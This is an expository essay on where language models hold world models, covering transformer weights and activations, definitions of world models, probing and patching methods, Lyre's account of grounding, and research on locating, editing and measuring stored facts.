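# Where language models hold their representations of the world, and what sensors and robot bodies would add

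## Weights, activations, world models and grounding

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing. Although nobody puts a map or a colour chart into these networks, researchers find internal states in them that correspond to the positions of cities, the ordering of colours or the layout of a game board. Many of these researchers call such states "world models".

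If language models represent the world, we can ask which parts of the network hold those representations, and what would change if the network got its information from cameras, other sensors or a robot body instead of from human writing. Holger Lyre, a philosopher at the University of Magdeburg, addresses both questions at the end of *Understanding AI* (2024), where he argues that language models already understand, in an elementary sense, the language they produce. He says that the world models are in the parameters, and that direct causal contact with the world comes in degrees. To judge either answer, we need to know something about how the network works, and we need a stricter definition of "world model" than the usual one.

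### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. To process the unfinished sentence "The cup is above the table, so the table is below the", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers, or vector, for every token in the vocabulary. All these vectors have the same length, which is 4,096 in the 32-layer, Llama-architecture model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines. The example sentence becomes about thirteen vectors, and the two occurrences of "table" start out with identical ones because the lookup ignores context.

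The vectors then pass through the layers one after another. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes an increment and adds it to the vector at every position:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer removes it.

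Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several "heads" working in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the output of one head at position i as Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O, summed over all positions j up to and including i. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from position j and in what form it arrives. The proportions aᵢⱼ, which add up to one, determine how much each position contributes. To get them, the head multiplies xᵢ by a "query" matrix and xⱼ by a "key" matrix, takes the dot product of the results, scales it, and normalises across positions. In the example, heads could carry information about "cup" and "above" to the final "the", where the model makes its prediction.

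The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It computes g(x W_in) W_out, where g is a simple non-linear function. Each column of W_in detects a pattern in x. If the pattern is present, the corresponding neuron takes a high value, and the network multiplies the matching row of W_out by that value and adds the result to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole input. The model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has predicted well, "cup" has one of the highest probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to predict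 the next one.

### Two places to look

All the numbers in that walk-through are either weights or activations. The weights (parameters) are the entries of the embedding, query, key, W_V, W_O, W_in, W_out and unembedding matrices. Training fixed them, and they are the same for every sentence. The activations are the residual-stream vectors, the neuron values and the proportions aᵢⱼ, which the network computes afresh for each input. Researchers often call the aᵢⱼ "attention weights", although they are activations. Replacing "above" with "below" in the sentence changes the activations from that word onwards but none of the weights.

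Weights and activations are both candidates for where a language model holds its world model. The fact that Lima is in Peru must somehow be in the weights, since nothing else in the network persists from one text to the next. But suppose a sentence says that a particular cup is above a particular table. Any representation of this must be in the activations, because the weights were final before anyone wrote the sentence.

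Lyre gives the first answer, that a language model's world models "reside in the parameters (connection strengths)" of its "foundation model". Self-supervised learning on huge amounts of text produces the foundation model, which is then fine-tuned with human feedback, and Lyre argues that the model picks up most of its knowledge of the world in the first stage. But the evidence he cites is about activations. He describes a space with one axis per neuron, in which each representation is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' activation strengths, and he points to studies where distances between such points mirror similarities in the world. His conclusion can still stand on a charitable reading, because training changes only the weights, so any disposition to produce this geometry must be in them. Read this way, it is a claim about what generates the representations, and it leaves open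 where the representation of a given situation is.

In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) gives the rival answer that the world model is in the activations and tokens are only the interface. Dubois relies mainly on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose activations encode the board. Dubois also lists as a limitation that language models keep no stored state and have to derive it again from the context on every pass. The paper is a response to Yann LeCun's complaint that language models predict words instead of states of the world. Dubois therefore contrasts activations with tokens and hardly discusses the weights, so Lyre and Dubois can both be right.

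Most experiments have studied activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, gave a three-billion-parameter Llama model prompts such as "The cup is above the table" and searched its activations for directions corresponding to the three axes of space. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that there has been little progress in understanding how parameters compute with the representations that others have found. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few pieces matter on any one input. They started from the fact that although the weights are fixed, which of them have an effect depends on the input. A weight has no effect if it responds to a direction in which the present activations have no component, or if it feeds a neuron that is at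 zero.

### A definition that experiments can check

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition, which they wrote after watching heated arguments in which it was unclear what people disagreed about. The definition starts with a world W, which can be anything. An observation function α turns the world into input data X, and the network f turns X into output Y. To describe what happens inside the network, the definition splits f into f₁, which maps the input to an internal space Z, and f₂, which maps Z to the output. In a transformer, Z can be the residual-stream vectors of all tokens after a given layer.

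The internal space Z contains a world model M if there is a function g from Z to M, and a function φ₁ from W to M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Two routes from the world to M must give the same result. One goes directly, by describing the world in simplified terms. The other goes through observation, the first half of the network, and then g. Real networks satisfy this only approximately, which the definition allows.

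Both g and φ₁ must also come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise every network would have a world model, because we could choose any g and call its output M. A very complicated g would also do the interesting computation itself, instead of the network doing it. A simple g is usually linear, or just the value of a single neuron. A simple φ₁ often has to be something a person can readily judge, which is vague but workable with human labellers.

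Li and colleagues apply the definition to a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues also describe a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner.

| Part | Sentiment neuron | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| World W | Reviewers, their feelings, the writing of reviews | The real living room |
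| Observation α | Writing and collecting the reviews | A camera |
| Input X | Review text | Camera images |
| Internal space Z | Neuron activations | Activations inside the control network |
| Output Y | Next character | Signals to the motors |
| Model M | The writer's sentiment | The robot's state on a floor plan |
| φ₁, from W to M | A person labels the sentiment | Simplifying the room to the floor plan |
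| g, from Z to M | The value of one neuron | A simple function of the activations |

By this definition, a world model is in Z, the activations. The weights make up f₁, which produces Z from the input. The definition therefore settles part of the location question by stipulation, and someone who sides with Lyre would say that it wrongly excludes the weights from the world model and counts only what they produce.

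Several tests rule out trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could get M straight from the input. Suppose a ceiling camera looks straight down on the vacuum cleaner, a white robot on a dark floor. The robot's position is then a weighted average of pixel positions, which is a linear function of the image, so finding it inside the network would not show that the network had learned it. The input can also contain the state in a less obvious way. Floris Takens proved that a run of successive readings of a single quantity usually contains a distorted copy of the full state of the system behind it, and that 2n + 1 readings are enough for a system with n dimensions. A network that forecasts such a series may therefore appear to have reconstructed the system when the reconstruction was already in the input. "Equally simple" is hard to define when the input and internal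 space differ greatly in size, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function as a control and checking whether a probe still succeeds.

Word statistics are the most important case for language models. Li and colleagues warned that the geography Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2's activations might not count as learned, because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and averaged them over the words in a name. A linear probe on this average is in effect a linear function of the words in the name, so it is close to the simple function specified in the test. On places worldwide, it explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in coordinates, against 87 per cent for the activations of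 Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which already identify the place, reached 79 per cent on the places they cover. Llama-2's geography strictly passes the test, since no fixed vectors match it, but by a much smaller margin than the 87 per cent alone would suggest.

A world model is *emergent* if M cannot be obtained by a simple function of the output. A network trained to classify sentiment fails, because the task itself forces sentiment into it. A network trained to predict the next character passes. (Li and colleagues use the word in this sense only. It has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

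The last test is whether the model is *causal*. One half of Z might contain a good model of the world while f₂ takes its input entirely from the other half. The strongest condition is that M completely determines the output, which may be achievable for a network that does modular arithmetic but is hopeless for ChatGPT. A weaker condition is that M determines some varying aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues checked this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron while the network generated text. The network produced negative reviews when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive ones when it was fixed at one, though the neuron does not determine the next character. A later paper has questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

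They add that a world model may be *local*, holding only for some inputs, and speculate that this is the most we can hope for in a general-purpose system.

### Other meanings of "world model"

Many researchers judge a system's world model by its behaviour. Li and colleagues reject this test because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that such a program has a model of the game. Lyre avoids resting his case on behaviour for much the same reason, citing Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Lyre notes that such a table would be impossibly large, but this only shows that Blockhead could not be built, not that good behaviour is evidence of one mechanism over another.

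Other definitions of a world model require more than Li and colleagues' does. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model accordingly includes a transition function, which predicts what comes next from a state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, requires a model of how the environment changes under intervention, not only of how observations vary together. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out actions and require only a representation of the current state. They note that a system reinforcement-learning researchers call a world model need not contain a world model in this narrower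 sense.

Results on world models can seem to conflict partly because researchers define the term differently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. A network whose activations hold the position of every piece on a board, but which cannot work out what a move would do, has a world model by Li and colleagues' definition but not by the Shanghai team's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is contested whether language models have world models. Part of that disagreement is about what the term means.

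### Probes, ablation and patching

The usual way to look for g is with a probe. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at some layer and position, and fits a linear function from them to a property such as latitude, holding some inputs back for testing. If the probe succeeds, the property is available at that layer in a simple form. This doesn't show that later layers use it, since in a space of thousands of dimensions some linear function may well pick out a property that plays no part in the output. The result also depends on which inputs are held back. When Barenholtz held back a whole continent at a time instead of random places, the probes on every representation, including those on Llama-2, did worse than guessing the average coordinates of the missing places. A representation is hard to call a map if the probe fails on places outside the regions used to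 fit it.

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses a representation. In ablation, they remove something, for example by setting a neuron or a direction in the residual stream to zero, and check how the output changes. If the prediction fails, the missing part mattered on that input, though perhaps only because setting an activation to zero can put the network in a state it never enters in normal operation. If the output stays the same, another part may have made up for the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test their weight components by removing the supposedly unnecessary ones in many combinations, including some chosen to do the most damage, because random removal can miss the harmful combinations.

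Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The cup is above the table" and on "The cup is below the table", then copy the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the model then continues as though the cup were below the table, those activations carry the difference between the two sentences. But copying a whole vector transfers everything that differs, including the fact that one text contained the word "below", so the experiment alone can't show whether the vector represents the spatial relation or only the word. Editing only the direction that a probe has found is more specific.

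A failed edit is also hard to interpret. In Othello-GPT, changing the board state at one layer altered the predicted moves, but less reliably than changing it at several layers. Li and colleagues explain that several layers build up the board model in the residual stream and several layers read it from there. An edit in one place leaves unedited copies at earlier positions, which later layers can still read.

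All of these are interventions on the model. A network that only receives text cannot intervene on the world, for example by moving the actual cup and observing what follows.

### Lyre's three kinds of grounding

Even if a network has a learned, causal world model in the sense above, one may still ask what makes it a model *of* the world, or what gives the network's words meaning. Philosophers call this the problem of grounding. Lyre derives three kinds of grounding, each a matter of degree, from three families of theories of meaning.

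*Functional grounding* comes from the role an item plays within a system. The bishop in chess is the piece that moves along diagonals, and it doesn't refer to anything further in the world. Lyre's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. He argues that it acquired the roles of the pieces in this way. He says Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not acquire them, because it relied largely on built-in rules and brute search. Words also have such roles. For example, someone who says that ants are insects is committed to ants being animals. Lyre thinks language models have a decent amount of functional grounding.

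*Social grounding* extends a word's role beyond the system to its use in a community of speakers. It draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that meaning lies in shared practice. Lyre thinks language models have a weak form of it, which grows as people include them in more conversations. He compares the strongest models to young children in this respect, but this is his impression and is not based on measurement.

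*Causal grounding* requires a causal connection between a word or representation and the thing it is about, as in the theories of reference that follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Lyre distinguishes direct grounding, which runs through the system's own senses and actions, from indirect grounding, which runs through the writing of people who saw and handled the things they wrote about. Language models trained on text have only the indirect form. Lyre uses a thought experiment about Papageno, a man who knows the world only through media, to argue that there are many steps between the two forms.

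Lyre's case for indirect grounding depends on world models. He argues that text mirrors the world, that training extracts some of the mirrored structure, and that the resulting geometry partly resembles the world. The "learned" test is therefore relevant to his argument, though it weakens it less than one might expect. If much of the geography in Llama-2 is already present in fixed word vectors, it still got there through people who knew where the places were. But then a list of word vectors must also have some indirect grounding. Lyre could accept this because he treats grounding as a matter of degree, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that language models go beyond word statistics.

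Lyre's distinction is about what Li and colleagues call α, the function that turns the world into input. For the vacuum cleaner, α is a camera, and for the sentiment neuron, it is thousands of customers writing reviews. Li and colleagues' definition treats the two alike, so a network could in principle have the same M whichever way the data reached it. For Lyre, the difference in α separates direct from indirect grounding, even if everything inside the network were the same.

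## How knowledge of the world is stored in the weights

Lyre's claim that world models reside in the parameters leaves open which of the billions of parameters matter for a given fact, whether a fact is stored in a specific place at all, and whether the network stores facts separately from the mechanisms that use them. Researchers have studied these questions mostly with short encyclopedia facts, which are easy to check and change. Their early answer, that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers towards the middle of the network, was partly right.

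### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of them works like a lookup memory, and much of the later work on stored facts builds on this idea. In their terms, the layer's formula g(x W_in) W_out is a sum over its neurons:

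FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

The "key" kᵢ is column i of W_in, the "value" vᵢ is row i of W_out, and the coefficient mᵢ is the value of neuron i. (Attention has keys and values too, but they are unrelated to these.)

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model. For each key, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, the patterns had more to do with the topic. One key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, whatever the last words were.

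The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix shows which next token it predicts. In the lower ten layers this token almost never matched the word that followed the key's best example, and in the upper layers it matched in at most 3.5 per cent of cases. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so these matches are not just chance, but most entries are clearly not simple pairs of a context and its next word. A layer does the arithmetic of a memory, but it does not store one fact per slot. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in the sum.

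Researchers still use this idea. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that these keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into readable parts. But a key that responds to television shows isn't a fact about any of them, so we also need to know how a network gets from a name to a fact about the thing it names.

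### From a subject to an answer

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the attribute the model must supply is Apple. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) each processed about 1,200 such prompts. For each model, they used only prompts that it completed correctly.

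They began by blocking attention from the final position to other positions, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the effect at earlier layers. So the final position picks up the relation first and information about the subject later.

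As a language model processes the name of a subject, its layers add related information to the vector at the name's last token. Geva and colleagues read this vector through the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the tokens included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the averaged input embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2. Setting ten successive early feed-forward updates to zero reduced the share by about 88 per cent, whereas doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. The early feed-forward layers therefore add most of this information, and do so before it is clear which attribute the model will need, since the relation usually comes after the subject.

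Attention then picks out the right attribute. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, attention at some layer sent the final position an update whose top token was the model's eventual answer. Feed-forward layers did this in 31.3 per cent. The attention heads did more than copy the subject's top token, since the answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's vector just before this step. In 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the matrices W_V and W_O of a single head already mapped the subject's tokens to the answer. The unembedding matrix gives only an approximate reading of intermediate vectors, especially in early layers, but the knockouts do not depend on it.

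Language models store facts in both their attention weights and their feed-forward weights, in proportions that vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations are concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen, a more recent family.

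### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known attempt to pin facts to particular weights is older. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of patching that they call causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations.
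2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and layer, and let the rest of the computation continue.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of them. At that position, feed-forward updates had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. (*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a synthetic model with just two layers, and there too the earlier feed-forward layer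 scored higher.)

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They tested this by rewriting a fact in the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the output matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a store of many key-value pairs, with Wk ≈ v for each key k and value v, both column vectors. Here a key is the whole pattern of neuron values that a subject produces, rather than one neuron's input weights.

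The new key k\* is the average pattern at the subject's last token over a set of texts ending in the subject's name. To get the new value v\*, an optimiser searches for an output vector that makes the model give the desired answer, "Paris" for example, while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The edited matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly and otherwise disturb the existing pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

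Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*)

C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text, and it shows which directions the keys for other subjects lie in. The added matrix is called "rank one" because it is one column times one row.

Two dimensions are enough to see what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key at first returns itself. We want the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead. The numerator of Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1. The added matrix has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which gives

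Ŵ = first row (0, 0), second row (1, 1)

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), some overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The third key belongs to a subject that the edit was not meant to affect. It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change.

The covariance is there to limit this damage. Suppose the key (0.6, 0.8) is extremely common in the Wikipedia sample. C⁻¹k\* is then almost perpendicular to that key, which returns (0.6, 0.8) again. But (0, 1), which the first version left unchanged, now returns about (0.75, 0.25). In two dimensions, an edit can leave only one other key unchanged. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room to protect more keys, but it also has to handle many subjects.

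In practice, the edits did only modest damage to other facts. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, and used 7,500 of them to edit GPT-2 XL one at a time. After a ROME edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one practically every time on the original wording and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. On similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, against 78.1 per cent before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same statement did nearly as well on paraphrases, but on similar subjects the right answer was more probable in only 40.4 per cent of cases.

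### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Tracing pointed to these layers and editing them worked, but these results alone do not show that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and tested whether edits worked better where the tracing effect for that fact was stronger.

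Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would change the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range normally edited, yet edits within that range still worked on them. ROME raised the probability of the new answer by at least 96 per cent of the possible amount at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer out of a noisy prompt, the form of editing closest to tracing. Tracing still added at most about three percentage points to the explained variance.

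Meng and colleagues reported that edits work best in the layers that causal tracing identifies. But they compared averages over many facts, and those averages can agree even when tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

This can happen because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose that five layers together add 3 units in a direction that favours "Seattle", and an edit to a sixth layer adds 10 units in favour of "Paris". The model will answer "Paris", although the weights that produced "Seattle" haven't changed. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Causal tracing finds activations that carry a fact, and a successful edit finds weights that can override it, but neither necessarily finds the weights in which training stored it. Both are therefore weaker evidence of where a fact is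 stored than they once seemed.

Their results come from short English prompts and two older models of up to 6 billion parameters, but later practice has moved in the same direction. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME to an editing toolkit's default layer without running causal tracing.

### What an edit leaves behind

A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits, although they state the same fact. This is because, in ROME's formula, an edit responds to the key that the name "Space Needle" produces, and a prompt that begins with Seattle and asks for its landmark doesn't produce that key. In this respect, a model's knowledge of Seattle is unlike a map, where moving the Space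 Needle to Paris would change the answer to any question about either place.

Some consequences of an edit do seem to follow. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text in which he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Both claims fit the new profession, but the edit implied neither. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible claims for which there is no evidence. The optimiser found a value that associates the subject with medicine in general, and the rest of the network produced the details.

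Inserted facts also appear to differ physically from learned ones. In the worked example, both rows of the added matrix were multiples of (1, 0). Every ROME edit similarly adds a matrix whose rows are all multiples of a single vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can reveal which layer was edited. If learned facts left the same trace, an edited layer would hardly stand out. So an edit may fail to change an implied fact because the method writes an isolated entry, and that failure is not enough to conclude that training writes isolated entries too.

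### How much the weights can hold

Another approach measures the total knowledge in the weights, regardless of where it is stored. Choosing one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so if a person might come from any of 1,024 towns, their birthplace takes 10 bits to store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and found that they can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the birthplace would take about five parameters. The figure stayed the same when each parameter was compressed to 8 bits, so a quarter of the physical storage held facts. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

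*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, cites a figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues. This figure measures data that a model has memorised without generalising, whereas the lower figure measures facts that a model can use in answers. The two are close enough to suggest a real limit in this range.

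A language model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, which favors storing structure from which many facts can be derived. For example, a list of the distances between all pairs of 1,000 cities has 499,500 entries, but they can all be calculated from the cities' coordinates, which are only 2,000 numbers. A network with limited capacity that has to predict many such distances will do better if its weights encode something like the coordinates. This doesn't prove that training finds the compact version, but it explains why a network trained only to predict words might come to contain a map. Facts that can't be derived from others, such as someone's birthplace or the name of a company's chief executive, must be stored separately.

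### Separating facts from general computation

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, described above, splits weight matrices into pieces and identifies which ones matter on a given input. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights by how widely the model uses each piece.

Training minimises the loss, a measure of prediction error. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. A passage that a model has memorised word for word usually depends on a few sharply curved directions, which differ from passage to passage. Suppose that each of 100 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the other 99. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.5. A direction that every passage uses, with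 a curvature of only 5 for each, has an average of 5. Averaging over many passages therefore leaves the loss more curved in the directions used for shared skills than in those used for memorised specifics.

Computing the full curvature of a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it for one matrix at a time. They record the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss responds to changes there. From the covariance of each they obtain eigenvectors, vⱼ for the inputs and uᵢ for the outputs, with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of simple components:

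W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The product λᵢμⱼ is an estimate of each component's curvature. In parts of three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The edited model could continue only 3.4 per cent of a set of training passages word for word, down from 99.9 per cent. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions about a text supplied in the prompt, 74 to 86 per cent on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

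Accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed after the edit, while accuracy on company chief executives, among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78 per cent. Common facts seem to share weight directions with much else the model does, and rare facts seem to depend on directions with little other use. The edit did make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the separation wasn't fully automatic, because the researchers needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to change. Even so, Lyre's "parameters" include at least two kinds of thing: specific facts, and general procedures that work on whatever the prompt contains.

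### A table built for lookup

If networks use much of their capacity for lookup, a designer could give them a real lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a module called Engram that does this. The paper gives an example in which an ordinary network, without such a table, takes six layers to recognise a fixed phrase. As the model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", its vector at "Wales" first represents a country, then a royal title in layer 4, and the particular woman only in layer 6.

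Engram takes the last two or three tokens at each position and ignores differences such as capital letters. Hash functions, which turn any input into a table address, convert the tokens into several addresses, and the module joins the vectors it finds there into one vector e. Since different phrases can share an address and the same phrase can mean different things, a gate decides how much of the result to use:

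α = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at that position and d is its length. Both vectors are normalised first, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The module then adds α W_V e, slightly smoothed over neighbouring positions, to the residual stream. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero. α tended to be higher at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great".

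Cheng and colleagues compared this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward blocks. With total parameters and computation fixed, the best results came from moving 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are idle on a given token from the blocks to the table. A 27-billion-parameter Engram model beat its mixture-of-experts counterpart by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a reasoning test. The researchers attribute the gain in reasoning to lookup freeing layers for other work. Representations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

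They also switched the table off in the trained model. The results resemble those of Merullo and colleagues, though the models and tests are different:

| Share of original performance kept | Flat weight components deleted (Merullo and colleagues) | Engram table switched off (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | 29–44% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% | 81–93% |

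Cheng and colleagues infer that the table is the model's main store of factual knowledge, which may be too strong. They acknowledge that the rest of the network never had to work without the table during training. If the table identifies the phrase "Princess of Wales" as one person, then without it the later layers may also fail to retrieve facts about her that they store themselves. The two experiments more firmly support the claim that recalling facts and reading a new text depend on partly different weights, which a designer can separate further.

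### What later training changes

Lyre adds in *Understanding AI* that fine-tuning with human feedback gives a model a first kind of social grounding, but that its knowledge of the world comes mainly from pretraining, the earlier training stage. The work on recall supports the claim about knowledge. GPT-2 and GPT-J were never trained with human feedback, yet pretraining alone gave them the enriched subjects, the attention heads that extract attributes and the editable facts described above.

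*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. If facts take that much repetition, a comparatively short second stage of training can't add very many.

It could still damage or hide them. When Meng and colleagues, as a comparison, fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on one false statement, the share of similar subjects for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 83.0 to 10.3 per cent. Training with human feedback uses many varied examples and should do less damage, but it changes the same weights, as does any later training on images or robot movements. Lyre's "mainly" is therefore reasonable as a claim about where the knowledge comes from, but much less secure as a claim that the knowledge survives unchanged.

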